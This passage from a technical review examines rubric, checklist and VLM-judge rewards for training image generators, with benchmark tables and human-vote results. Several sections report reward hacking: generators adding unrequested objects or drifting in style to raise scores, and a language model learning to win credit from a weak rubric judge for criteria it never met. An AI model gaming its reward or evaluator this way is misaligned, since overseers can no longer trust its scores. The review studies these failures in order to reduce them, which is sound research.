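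The weights also depend on the type of prompt. Text rendering gets more weight for posters and other typographic images, while aesthetics and deformities get more for portraits. This could stop a reward that is easy to increase from dominating where it matters least, if the team has correctly anticipated which flaws each type of prompt will produce.

*WeLM-Image* reports strong benchmark results, including the highest overall score among the open models it tested on PRISM-Bench, which covers imagination, style and composition. But it reports no human ratings and no results from training with any of the four rewards removed. The benchmark scores therefore cannot show whether the specialized detectors reduced gaming or whether the gains came from the model's architecture, data and other training.

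## Checklists and learned rubrics as rewards

A checklist takes less preparation than building a detector for each flaw, which requires labelled examples of that flaw. A single VLM judge answers many explicit questions about an image, and a formula turns the answers into a reward. How much this protects against gaming depends on which questions affect the reward and how well the judge answers them.

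### How VisionReward scores an image

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides image quality into five dimensions: match to the prompt, composition, technical quality, fidelity, and safety and emotion. These dimensions contain 18 narrower properties and 61 yes/no questions. Clarity, for example, has five levels from "very clear" to "completely blurry". An annotator picks a level, which fixes the answers to four questions, such as whether the image is very clear and whether it avoids being blurry. Annotating 48,000 images this way produced about three million answers.

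The researchers used these answers to fine-tune CogVLM2, an open VLM, as the judge. For the match to the prompt they use VQAScore instead. The reward is a weighted count of the "yes" answers:

$$R = \sum_{i} w_i\,\mathbb{1}[A_i = \text{yes}]$$

The weights $w$ come from logistic regression on 44,000 human choices between two images. For each pair, the regression predicts which image people preferred from $\sigma(\Delta X \cdot w)$, where $\Delta X$ is the difference between the two images' answers. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with a weighted checklist in place of a neural network's score. The procedure sets any negative weight to zero, so a generator never earns reward by failing a question.

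VisionReward predicts human choices about as well as a scalar score does. On the HPDv2 test set, it was right on 81.7% of pairs, compared with 83.3% for HPSv2, a scalar score. On the harder test set introduced with VisionReward, it was right on 59.5%, compared with 55.6% for HPSv2.

### Questions with no weight

Xu and colleagues list weights for 60 image questions, and 27 of the weights are zero, so those questions have no effect on the reward. Five others only check whether an image contains something to judge, such as a face or a hand. The question about whether the image matches the prompt has a weight of 2.35, more than all the others combined. The question about avoiding an empty image has a weight of 0.58, and no other question has a weight above 0.21.

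All four questions about realistic detail have a weight of zero, although images that passed them were somewhat more likely to win people's votes. This is probably because images with unrealistic details tend to have other faults too, and once the regression accounts for those faults, realism adds nothing to its predictions.

That overlap exists in ordinary images, but training can remove it. If a generator learns to make sharp, well-composed pictures with unrealistic details, the reward will not fall. Regression keeps the questions that best predict choices between existing images, but a question that looks redundant on those images may be the only one that detects a new exploit.

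Deformed hands have little effect on the reward either. Three of the four questions about hand quality have no weight, and the fourth has a weight of 0.07. Logging the unweighted answers would not help much, because the judge was right only 26% of the time on whether hands were essentially correct and 38% of the time on whether they avoided obvious errors.

### Testing the dominance rule on video

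Xu and colleagues use VisionReward to choose training pairs for Diffusion-DPO. They compare total scores, as is usual, but also apply the dominance rule, keeping a pair only if the winner scores at least as high as the loser on every dimension.

They tested the rule on CogVideoX-5B, a text-to-video generator, using a video checklist with 64 questions in nine dimensions. Each run used about 5,000 pairs and 300 training steps. The table shows the resulting scores.

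| Dimension | Base model | Plain DPO | DPO with dominance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the prompt | 1.733 | 1.697 | 1.766 |
| Quality | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.688 |
| Motion | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.042 |
| Physics | 0.344 | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| Preservation of shapes | 0.653 | 0.741 | 0.721 |
| Total | 4.303 | 4.515 | 4.573 |

Plain DPO raised the total score but lowered the score for matching the prompt, a trade that a weighted sum allows. With the dominance rule, both rose. These results show that the rule changed which parts of the proxy reward rose, but they don't show whether the videos looked better to people, because VisionReward both selected the training pairs and produced the scores.

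The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the rule, because the researchers required a gap of 0.8 in total score for plain DPO and 0.6 with the rule to get equal numbers of pairs. In the plain run, 72% of the pairs already satisfied the rule, so the two training sets were fairly similar in that respect.

Motion fell by 36% in the plain run and by 21% with the rule. All four questions about moving objects have zero weight, because people choosing between videos did not favour more movement. The motion score therefore reflects only the camera, so the rule cannot prevent a loss of object movement.

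Even the camera's share of the score fell, although no pair in the dominance run rewarded a lower motion score. Ties could explain this. Two nearly still videos can get the same answers to every motion question, and the stiller one may then win because its shapes distort less.

Stricter versions of the rule did not help. Requiring dominance on each of the 20 narrower properties gave a total of 4.539, and requiring it on every question gave 4.514, almost the same as plain DPO.

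The independent evidence comes from a smaller model, CogVideoX-2B. Training it with VisionReward and the dominance rule raised its scores on VBench, a separate video benchmark, from 55.6 to 57.6 for scenes and from 68.4 to 71.5 for prompts with several objects. This experiment had no plain DPO run, so it does not isolate the effect of the rule.

### Image training that showed no gaming

For images, Xu and colleagues trained the generator SDXL. They generated eight images for each of about 63,000 prompts and found 760,000 pairs that satisfied the dominance rule, about 43% of all pairs. If the five dimensions were independent and never tied, only about 6% of pairs would qualify, so the dimensions often agree or tie. For comparison, they trained on a similar number of pairs chosen by HPSv2 and on human choices from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore. The table gives the results on DrawBench,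 a set of test prompts.

| Score | Base model | Pairs chosen by people | Pairs chosen by HPSv2 | Pairs chosen by VisionReward, dominance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.273 | 0.279 | 0.277 | 0.279 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.463 | 5.511 | 5.599 | 5.612 |
| HPSv2 | 0.282 | 0.286 | 0.292 | 0.289 |
| PickScore | 22.25 | 22.45 | 22.58 | 22.61 |

Training on pairs chosen by HPSv2 improved every held-out score, so these scores show no sign of overoptimization that the checklist could have prevented. The training method may explain this. DPO used a fixed set of images generated by SDXL before this training, so the reward model never scored any exploits that might have emerged in the generator's images during training.

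People comparing the images also preferred those from the VisionReward run. Together with the scores, this is evidence that the run produced better final images. It doesn't show whether the checklist or the dominance rule was responsible, because no image run used VisionReward without the rule.

### Writing a rubric from 256 preference pairs

VisionReward needed millions of annotated answers, but AutoRubric-T2I, the method from Kao and colleagues, learns its criteria from only 256 human choices between images. It works in four steps:

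1. Gemini 3 Flash looks at each pair, explains why people might have preferred the winner, and turns the explanation into general rules.
2. A smaller VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, checks every image against every rule. An image's score on a rule is the probability that the VLM assigns to the answer "yes".
3. A regression finds the weights that best predict the human choices, and the method keeps up to 20 rules with the largest positive weights.
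4. Gemini examines 16 pairs that the current rubric ranks wrongly and writes new rules to cover what it missed. The method then returns to the second step, for ten rounds in all, and keeps the rubric that does best on separate validation pairs.

The regression minimizes

$$\lambda \sum_j |w_j| \;-\; \sum_i \log \sigma\Big(z_i \sum_j w_j\,\Delta s_{ij}\Big)$$

where $\Delta s_{ij}$ is the difference between the two images' scores on rule $j$ in pair $i$, and $z_i$ is 1 if people chose the first image and −1 if they chose the second. The second term rewards correct predictions. The first penalizes the total size of the weights, which pushes redundant rules to exactly zero. During training, the reward is the weighted sum of the "yes" probabilities, and the same rules apply to every prompt.

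A learned rubric can inherit biases from the human choices it is learned from. In one rubric learned from HPSv3's preference data, a rule about sophisticated lighting, colour and atmosphere has the largest weight (1.52). Under another rule, with a weight of 0.76, the judge should put composition and atmosphere above literal accuracy, including object counts, when one image looks much better. The rule against leaving out requested objects to make a scene more attractive has a weight of only 0.02.

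Scoring images on separate criteria makes the judge's scores more informative. When Qwen3-VL-8B gave each image one overall score, it scored both images equally in about 63% of the pairs in MMRB2, a test set of human choices. With the learned rubrics, it picked the preferred image about 62% of the time, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3 and 57.4% for PickScore. Fewer ties matter in group-relative training, which gets no signal from a group of images with equal scores.

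### Rubrics compared with preference scores

Kao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO on HPSv3, on PickScore, and on rubrics learned from each score's preference data. They also adapted AutoRule, an earlier method for text that extracts rules from a model's explanations and weights them equally. The table gives overall benchmark scores for short and long prompts.

| Training reward | UniGenBench++ short | UniGenBench++ long | TIIF short | TIIF long |
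|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 65.3 | 62.7 |
| HPSv3 | 58.8 | 62.6 | 68.8 | 64.3 |
| AutoRule, HPSv3 data | 62.1 | 66.3 | 69.1 | 67.2 |
| AutoRubric-T2I, HPSv3 data | 62.7 | 66.9 | 71.6 | 67.9 |
| PickScore | 61.0 | 64.4 | 68.3 | 66.1 |
| AutoRule, PickScore data | 62.0 | 65.8 | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| AutoRubric-T2I, PickScore data | 62.4 | 67.7 | 70.8 | 69.0 |

HPSv3 training lowered the base model's UniGenBench++ score, while training with the rubric learned from the same kind of data raised it. But HPSv3 training improved the base model's score on TIIF, so whether it made the model worse depends on the benchmark.

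Training with the preference scores most clearly made the model worse at following requested styles. On short UniGenBench++ prompts, the style score fell from 87.6 to 81.2 with HPSv3 and to 84.8 with PickScore, but rose to about 90 with either learned rubric. On long prompts, it fell from 91.7 to 82.7 with HPSv3 and to 86.7 with PickScore, compared with 90.7 for the rubric learned from HPSv3 data and 93.5 for the one learned from PickScore data. The rubrics did not prevent every loss. On short prompts that tested grammar, the score fell from 62.3 to 58.6 with the rubric learned from HPSv3 data and to 53.2 with HPSv3 itself.

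The settings for these runs include a KL penalty of strength 0.01. The researchers changed only the reward, so the preference-score runs presumably had the same penalty. That makes this a better test than a comparison with unregularized training, but the researchers report only one strength, and a stronger penalty might have prevented the decline under HPSv3.

Careful selection of rules seems to explain only part of the benefit. On UniGenBench++, AutoRule with HPSv3 data scored 0.6 points below AutoRubric-T2I on both prompt lengths. The judge may matter more, since every rubric run used Qwen3-VL-8B, while HPSv3 is a fine-tuned version of an older VLM. The study did not include a run trained on one overall score from Qwen3-VL-8B, which would have separated the effect of the judge from that of the checklist. UniGenBench++ is also a checklist, which favours the rubric runs.

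Sample images give more direct evidence of overoptimization. One prompt asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, the generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and the image still got a high HPSv3 score. The generator trained on the rubric kept the requested objects and their arrangement. Other samples from the preference-score runs got worse as their rewards rose.

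The training curves do not measure this decline or show when image quality peaked, because they plot only the rewards and their spread. The rubric reward rose steadily. Its scores varied less than HPSv3's, which Kao and colleagues regard as noisy, and more than PickScore's, which they regard as insensitive. The benchmark tables do not show when quality peaked either, because they give one score for each run.

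### What 600 votes can show

Kao and colleagues also asked 30 people to choose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. The images came from the base model and from generators trained on a preference score, on AutoRule and on AutoRubric-T2I. People chose the AutoRubric-T2I image 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

The reported 95% interval, from 40.7% to 48.9%, is what 600 independent votes would give, but the votes cover only 20 prompts. If results vary between prompts as much as assumed earlier (a standard deviation of 20 points), the interval would run from roughly 35% to 54%. That is still well above 25%, so the small number of prompts does not overturn the main result.

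The larger limitation is that the study doesn't report how the other three generators split the remaining 55.2% of the votes. It is therefore unclear whether people preferred the preference-trained generator to the base model, or how far the rubric-trained generator beat it. A low share for the preference-trained generator would have been direct human evidence that training on the preference score did damage that training on the rubric avoided.

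The votes also don't measure diversity, because people saw only one image per method. The study reports no separate measure of diversity.

### Checklists written for each prompt

*RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a new checklist for every prompt, so the reward can cover details that one fixed rubric cannot, such as whether an image contains exactly three red apples. The VLM o4-mini generates criteria in several rounds, selects the ten most important, and scores each image 1 or 0 on each of them. The reward is the average of the ten scores.

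The researchers compared this reward with several others on four generators. Phi3 and Qwen2.5 produce an image token by token, while Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-dev are flow matching models, trained here with DiffusionNFT. On each generator, the runs differed only in their reward. The table shows the GenEval results.

| Training reward | Phi3 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen-Image | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.762 | 0.524 | 0.841 | 0.812 |
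| HPSv2 | 0.804 | 0.556 | 0.794 | 0.802 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.800 | 0.573 | 0.817 | 0.828 |
| CLIP score | 0.809 | 0.567 | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| X-Omni (sum of several scorers) | 0.808 | 0.557 | 0.854 | 0.833 |
| RubricRL | 0.847 | 0.601 | 0.909 | 0.897 |

Training with HPSv2 lowered GenEval scores on both flow models. Qwen-Image's accuracy on object positions dropped from 0.78 to 0.66 with HPSv2, while the checklist raised it to 0.83. HPSv2 did improve prompt-following for all four generators on DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts, but the checklist scored about one point higher.

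The checklist had an advantage on these tests because the instruction for choosing its ten criteria names both benchmarks. It reserves six or seven places for "GenEval-priority" criteria, such as object identity, colour, position and number, and the rest for qualities it associates with DPG-Bench. The training reward therefore measured much the same things as the tests, and neither test would reveal a loss in a quality outside the checklist.

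The benefit also depended on a strong judge. When Feng and colleagues replaced o4-mini with smaller VLMs, Phi3's GenEval score was 0.791 with a 3B judge, 0.796 with a 7B judge and 0.812 with a 32B judge. The 3B and 7B judges gave worse results than using HPSv2 or CLIP alone as the reward. Cutting the checklist to four criteria, with o4-mini still as the judge, gave only 0.787. A checklist can do worse than a scalar score if it is too short or its answers are too unreliable.

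Counting was a weak point for the smallest generator, Qwen2.5, whose accuracy RubricRL left at 0.25. Feng and colleagues blame the judge, which miscounts objects in poor images, but that may be only part of the reason. When the same judge picked the best four of eight images from the untrained generator, counting accuracy rose to 0.38, so its scores were somewhat informative. Since every criterion earned the same reward, training may have favoured those the generator could satisfy more easily.

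People compared images from the final trained generators for 100 prompts and picked RubricRL's most often. In a separate check, o4-mini's marks matched human judgments 94.8% of the time, but the researchers do not say whether the images came from generators trained on those marks. They report no held-out scores during training and no measure of diversity, so the experiments did not test how the checklist behaves under prolonged optimization.

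### The same judge with and without a rubric

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) compares training on the same VLM judge with and without a rubric, which the other studies do not do. To build the rubric, a VLM explains human choices between images, a check discards explanations that fail to predict the choice, and a language model organizes the rest into one rubric. One version has ten themes, which cover matters such as anatomy, lighting, lettering and AI artifacts.

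The judge reads the rubric, compares two images for the same prompt and picks a winner. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets −0.1. The reward is therefore based on a single judgment guided by written criteria, rather than on separate scores for each theme. The table shows the results for FLUX.1-dev.

| Judge | GenEval | TIIF | UniGenBench++ short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.66 | 71.1 | 61.0 |
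| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.72 | 73.8 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with rubric | 0.74 | 74.9 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.76 | 74.8 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5 with rubric | 0.78 | 76.2 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 75.7 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with rubric | 0.80 | 76.9 | 65.9 |

The rubric helped in every case, but the judge alone accounted for about 70–83% of each total gain in the table. GPT-5 without a rubric did about as well as Qwen3-VL-8B with one. A newer judge could also account for much of the difference between AutoRubric-T2I and HPSv3, though the two results are not fully comparable because AutoRubric-T2I, unlike this method, adds up separate scores.

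These judges have a known bias toward whichever image comes first. Qwen3-VL-8B matched a set of human choices 84.5% of the time with the images in their original order and 49.9% with the order reversed. The rubric narrowed that gap only from 34.6 points to 31.6. During training, this bias is probably more a source of noise than something the generator can exploit, because the generator cannot control which of its images comes first.

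*Auto-Rubric as Reward* rates the risk of reward hacking as high for PickScore and HPSv3 and low for its own method, but no experiment supports these risk ratings. The paper trains no generator on a preference score, collects no human ratings of the trained generators' images, and reports only final benchmark scores.

### Which qualities checklists have protected

The best-supported benefit of checklists is that they can preserve what the prompt explicitly asks for while training improves the image in other ways. Training with HPSv3 damaged requested styles, and training with HPSv2 damaged the arrangement of objects. Checklist rewards on the same generators mostly avoided these losses. The evidence comes from automatic benchmarks that resemble the checklists, with limited support from human votes.

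Structure may not be necessary for this protection. In Feng and colleagues' runs, training on the CLIP score also raised GenEval on both flow models where HPSv2 lowered it. The CLIP score is a single number, but it measures how well the image matches the prompt. The X-Omni sum of scorers raised GenEval too. Like the checklist, both rewards directly measure the quality that preference training damaged.

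The evidence is much weaker for qualities that the prompt does not mention. None of the four studies measured variety among images generated from the same prompt. None counted deformed hands or other artifacts in the trained generators' images, although several of the rubrics cover them. The studies also did not track held-out quality through a long training run, so they don't show whether a checklist delays the decline in quality or makes it smaller.

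## How rubric rewards have been gamed and restrained

A checklist rewards only what its questions cover, so a generator can score well even if its images are poor in other respects. The most detailed record of this in image generation comes from the company behind the Arena voting platform. Its researchers trained generators with checklist rewards, looked for exploits, and changed the reward in response.

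### Pairing a checklist with a preference score

The checklist comes from *Arena-T2I Hard*. Gemini 3 Pro splits each prompt into yes/no questions and records which questions depend on others. If the prompt asks for a red cat, the question about its colour depends on the one about whether there is a cat. A VLM judge, Qwen3.5-27B, answers the questions. If an image fails one, it also fails every question that depends on it. The reward is the share of questions the image passes.

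This rule closes a loophole in flat lists, where an image without a cat could still earn credit for redness if the judge applied the question to another object. A generator trained without the dependencies won 45.8% of comparisons with one trained on the full method.

Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 for 1,000 steps raised its HPSv3 score by 33% but lowered its checklist score by about 14%. Training it on the checklist instead raised the checklist score by 8% without improving HPSv3 or PickScore. On FLUX.1-dev, training on the checklist and PickScore together raised PickScore by 3.5% and the checklist score by 10.5%, more than the 6.8% gain from the checklist alone.

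People also compared the Stable Diffusion images, without seeing the automatic judge's verdicts. The table shows how often they chose images from the generator trained on the checklist and PickScore.

| Compared with | Votes | Chose checklist and PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 760 | 55.9% |
| PickScore | 274 | 56.2% |
| HPSv3 | 189 | 63.0% |
| Sum of four scalar scorers | 242 | 70.2% |
| ImageReward | 223 | 95.5% |

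If preferences are consistent across these comparisons, then under the Bradley-Terry model people would choose the base model's images over those from the HPSv3 run about 57% of the time, and over those from the four-scorer sum about 65% of the time. Training on either of those rewards therefore seems to have made the images worse, while training on the checklist and PickScore together made them slightly better.

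The Stable Diffusion runs used a KL penalty of strength 0.01, so the human evidence favors a structured reward over preference scores even when they are regularized. But the researchers report only one penalty strength, and a stronger one might have protected the HPSv3 run. The 6-point lead over PickScore alone is also small, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

### The parts of the larger reward

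Ban and colleagues extended this method to FLUX.2-dev, using DiffusionNFT for training. Their full reward has four parts:

- A preference model, built on the VLM Qwen3.6-27B, gives each image one score. It learned from about five million votes on images from more than 100 generators. In parallel runs, PickScore takes its place.
- A faithfulness checklist asks whether the image contains what the prompt requested. It has 182,230 questions for 10,000 training prompts and uses the same dependency rule.
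- A constraint checklist asks whether the image avoids what the prompt ruled out or did not request. It applies only when the prompt is strict.
- Exploit detectors look for two specific failures that appeared in an earlier run.

The next table gives each trained generator's win rate against the base model on 1,000 prompts, where 50% means no improvement. A VLM judge, either Gemini 3.5 Flash or GPT-5.4, compared each pair of images in both orders. Each win rate comes from the best of five checkpoints, saved every 30 steps up to step 150.

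| Training reward | Arena model, Gemini | Arena model, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, Gemini | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Preference, faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% | 57.7% | 53.7% |
| Preference, faithfulness, gated constraints | 64.2% | 56.1% | 58.1% | 61.1% |
| The same with exploit detectors | 63.5% | 56.7% | 57.1% | 58.5% |
| Merged weights of the last two | 66.0% | 57.2% | 62.6% | 62.3% |

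Two other runs used neither preference setup. One used the faithfulness checklist alone and won 36.6% of comparisons with Gemini as judge and 36.7% with GPT-5.4. The other used the multi-reward recipe released with DiffusionNFT and won 29.0% and 39.6%, respectively. That recipe uses five scalar rewards: PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP throughout, and GenEval and OCR in one stage each. Its poor result fits the earlier evidence that adding scorers does not by itself prevent damage, but its schedule and some of its prompts also differed from the other runs.

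Neither the preference model nor the faithfulness checklist helped much alone, but together they beat the base model under both judges. The checklist probably failed more because of what it leaves out than because of its format. In the earlier Stable Diffusion experiments, replacing PickScore with questions about lighting, composition and rendering worked almost as well, and the resulting generator won 48.3% of comparisons against the checklist-and-PickScore version.

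Adding checklists did not compensate for a weak preference model. With gated constraints in place, the win rate under Gemini rose from 53.7% when the preference model was trained on about 10,000 votes to 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with the full set.

Most of the 95% intervals extend about 2.5 points either way. With the Arena model and Gemini as the judge, the interval is 48.0–53.3% for the preference-only version and 61.7–66.6% for the version with gated constraints, a difference too large for sampling error to explain.

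The value of the constraint checklist is less certain, because the measured gain depends on the judge. With the Arena preference model, adding gated constraints gained 5.3 points under Gemini but only 0.4 under GPT-5.4. With PickScore, it gained 0.4 points under Gemini and 7.4 under GPT-5.4.

Both judges also used a rubric that partly resembles the training checklists. Two of its criteria cover the match between image and prompt, and one covers overall quality and artifacts. The resemblance may favour generators trained on checklists, although the low win rate for the faithfulness checklist alone shows that satisfying its questions was not enough to win.

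### Extra objects and missing detail

When Ban and colleagues trained on the faithfulness checklist alone, the generator washed out fine detail and dropped some of the requested style and scenery. Preference-score training, by contrast, made the images drift toward generic decoration and ignore some of what the prompt asked for.

Combining the two rewards brought back the requested objects but also led the generator to add others. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. A solid toy passes a question about whether toys are visible more easily than a vague shape in steam does, and no question in the faithfulness checklist penalizes the extra toy.

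The constraint checklist addresses this exploit. For strict prompts, it covers everything the prompt rules out, the required background and style, and any prominent addition the prompt did not request. It has 26,213 questions, about a seventh as many as the faithfulness checklist. But the training method normalizes each checklist's score separately and gives both a weight of 1, so on strict prompts the smaller checklist can matter as much as the larger one.

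Penalizing additions on every prompt makes an empty background a safe way to earn reward, because short prompts such as "cat in red moccasins" leave most of the scene unspecified. Ban and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3.1 Pro label each training prompt as strict, neutral or open, and applied the constraint score only to the 31% labelled strict.

This gate raised the win rate under Gemini from 60.5% to 64.2% with the Arena model and from 52.0% to 58.1% with PickScore. Under GPT-5.4, the gain was less than one point with the Arena model and 11 points with PickScore.

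The gate also misclassifies some prompts. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts by hand and agreed with the classifier 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict. They considered 20 of the 120 prompts it labelled strict to be neutral or open. On such prompts, the reward would still discourage legitimate scenery.

### Cancelling a reward instead of paying for compliance

Ban and colleagues next examined 205 failures from the best checkpoint trained with gated constraints. They found two recurring exploits: garbled or unrequested text, and a drift toward photorealism when the prompt asked for another style. They built a detector for each.

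The lettering detector needs only the generated image. The photorealism detector also needs an image that the frozen base model made from the same prompt, because style drift is hard to judge from a single image. It compares the two images in both orders to determine which looks more photographic, and it applies only when the prompt specifies a non-photographic style.

The detectors act as a veto on the preference reward. If $z$ is an image's normalized preference score, and $v$ is 1 when a relevant detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise, the reward becomes

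$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

If a detector finds garbled lettering in an image, a score of +1.2 drops to 0, while a score of −0.5 stays the same. If no detector finds an exploit, the score does not change, so the generator gets no extra reward for passing.

Ban and colleagues also tried replacing the veto with a fourth reward for passing the detectors, which gave much worse results. With the Arena model, the win rate judged by Gemini was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto. With PickScore, it was 41.9%, compared with 57.1%. The veto also did better with GPT-5.4 as the judge, by 9 points for the Arena model and 17 for PickScore.

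Ban and colleagues' explanation is that rewarding compliance gives the generator a new target to exploit. For example, a generator could earn the lettering reward by avoiding all text. Normalization may also have contributed. If 95% of images pass a detector and its results are normalized like the other rewards, a failing image scores 4.6 standard deviations below a passing one. The detector would then overwhelm the other rewards on the few images it flags, including any it flags by mistake.

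The veto is deliberately mild. Suppose an image has garbled lettering, a preference score of +1.2 and a faithfulness score of +0.8. The veto lowers its total from 2.0 to 0.8, which may still be above average for its prompt, so training may still favour it. *CARE* (2026), a method for language models, uses a stricter rule that sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any anti-exploit criterion. Applied to images, this rule would remove the remaining incentive, but a false alarm would also wipe out the rest of the image's reward.

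Adding the detectors did not improve the overall win rate. When the Arena model supplied the preference score, the win rate under Gemini was 63.5% with the detectors and 64.2% without them, and the two intervals overlap almost entirely. The detectors did change why the generator won. Clean lettering accounted for 9% of its wins, up from 3%, and faithfulness for 16%, up from 9%. These figures suggest that the lettering detector worked, but the study does not report how often either exploit occurred before and after the veto.

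The detectors also need to be limited to prompts where they are relevant. When Ban and colleagues applied them to every prompt, the win rate with the Arena model fell from 63.5% to 55.9% under Gemini, though it barely changed with PickScore.

The highest win rates came from averaging the weight changes of two generators, one trained with detectors and one without, so they are not evidence about any single reward. One generator lost clearly to the base model on 204 prompts and the other on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. Averaging two checkpoints from a single run gave a smaller benefit with the Arena model and none with PickScore. Part of the benefit may come from staying closer to the base model, since averaging two sets of changes that point in different directions gives a smaller change than either.

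### Resistance over a longer run

The study tracks quality throughout training only for the preference rewards. The win rate never rose above 50.7% with the Arena model and was below 50% from the first checkpoint with PickScore. Both runs were below 50% on faithfulness to the prompt and kept getting worse, while the Arena run stayed level with or ahead of the base model on aesthetics.

There are no matching curves for the structured rewards. However, the two best checkpoints from the run with detectors and the Arena model came at steps 60 and 90 of 150, which suggests that quality peaked in that run too. The results therefore show a higher peak for the structured reward, but not how far quality fell afterwards.

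Choosing the best checkpoint also inflates the win rates, because the researchers chose it with the same Gemini judge and the same 1,000 prompts used for the main results. They then tested the chosen checkpoints on 791 MMRB2 prompts not used in training or selection. The win rate was 52.7% for preference alone, 55.6% for preference and faithfulness, and 56.3% for the structured reward with gated constraints. The order was the same, but the structured reward's lead over preference alone shrank from 13.5 points to 3.6. Ban and colleagues suggest that the MMRB2 prompts are simpler and leave less room for improvement.

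Each result comes from a single random seed, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The preference baseline also had little protection against overoptimization. The printed training objective has no KL term, and the listed settings include only a weak one, with a coefficient of 0.0001 for FLUX.2. A stronger KL penalty might have limited the loss of faithfulness without any checklist.

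The parts of the reward may also miss the same flaws, because the Arena preference model starts from Qwen3.6-27B, and the same VLM answers both checklists and runs both detectors. The study did not measure variety among images for the same prompt, so it could not detect diversity collapse.

### A stronger base model

Ban and colleagues repeated the main comparison on Ideogram-4, a generator known for accurate lettering. Training damaged that ability, so they added an OCR reward to every run. A VLM transcribes the text in the image without seeing the prompt, and the reward depends on how closely the transcription matches the requested words. The baseline therefore combines a preference score with the OCR reward.

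| Training reward, with OCR | Arena model, Gemini | Arena model, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, Gemini | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.6% | 28.5% | 33.4% | 40.3% |
| Preference, faithfulness | 40.1% | 57.9% | 52.4% | 45.1% |
| Preference, faithfulness, gated constraints | 55.3% | 62.3% | 53.7% | 52.5% |

The preference reward did more damage here than on FLUX.2, perhaps because a stronger generator has more quality to lose. Adding the faithfulness checklist recovered much of the loss, but the judges differ by 18 points on the result with the Arena model. Only the version with gated constraints won more than half of the comparisons in each of the four columns. Ban and colleagues found no clear exploits in it and did not train a version with detectors.

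### What voters preferred

People also compared the trained models on the live Arena leaderboard, choosing between two images without knowing which generators made them. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1132.8 Elo to 1190.3 with gated constraints and to 1202.1 with merged weights. The merged model's 69-point lead over the base implies that people would prefer its images about 60% of the time. The rate was 66.0% with Gemini as the judge and 57.2% with GPT-5.4, so the Gemini result seems to overstate the gain.

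The improvement is clear given the reported errors of 14 points for the FLUX.2 base model and 13 for the merged version. It is also evidence from human evaluation that training on this reward, stopped at a good point, did more good than harm.

The result for Ideogram-4 is weaker. Its rating rose from 1204 ± 4 to 1223.5 ± 13, which implies a win rate of about 53%. The gain is about 20 ± 14 points if the reported errors are 95% margins, but the true gain could be zero if they are standard errors.

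These ratings are not fully independent of the training. Arena users supplied the training and validation prompts and the votes that trained the preference model, and then they judged the results. The leaderboard therefore measures whether the trained image model pleases the same group whose choices the preference model learned to predict. That is a fair measure of success on Arena, but people elsewhere might judge the images differently. Arena researchers also ran the study, although blind voting limits how much this could affect the ratings.

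The leaderboard does not show that structure caused the gain, because Ban and colleagues did not enter a version trained on preference alone. They compared rewards on FLUX.2 and Ideogram-4 using only VLM judges. The Stable Diffusion votes are the only human comparison between rewards in the two Arena studies.

### Gaming the judge behind the rubric

Language-model studies have tracked rubric gaming in more detail by having stronger judges recheck individual criteria during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions, with its answers scored against rubrics. One model judged the answers during training, and a panel of three stronger models checked its decisions.

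When a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded the medical model during training, the model increasingly learned to get credit for criteria it had not met. The whole panel rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. Quality on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger training judge, the whole panel rejected only 15% to 21% of the newly credited criteria, and quality was still improving when training ended.

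The judges usually erred by giving too much credit. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the answers never made, or accepted related but different points. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable judges in reinforcement learning, also concludes that rubric judges mostly err by accepting answers they should reject.

Some image judges have the same tendency. *Arena-T2I Hard* compared VLM answers with human labels on 1,810 questions about images from an untrained generator. Qwen3-VL-32B rejected only 49% of the items the images failed, while Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B rejected 81–85%. Neither Arena study measures how these errors change once a generator trains against the judge.

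A better judge cannot make up for a rubric that omits something important. In the strong-judge medical run, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the base model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

This is probably because 90.2% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. The wooden horse in the steam picture fits the same pattern, since the faithfulness checklist also rewards an image only for what it contains. Ban and colleagues' constraint checklist adds some of the missing penalties, but only on strict prompts.

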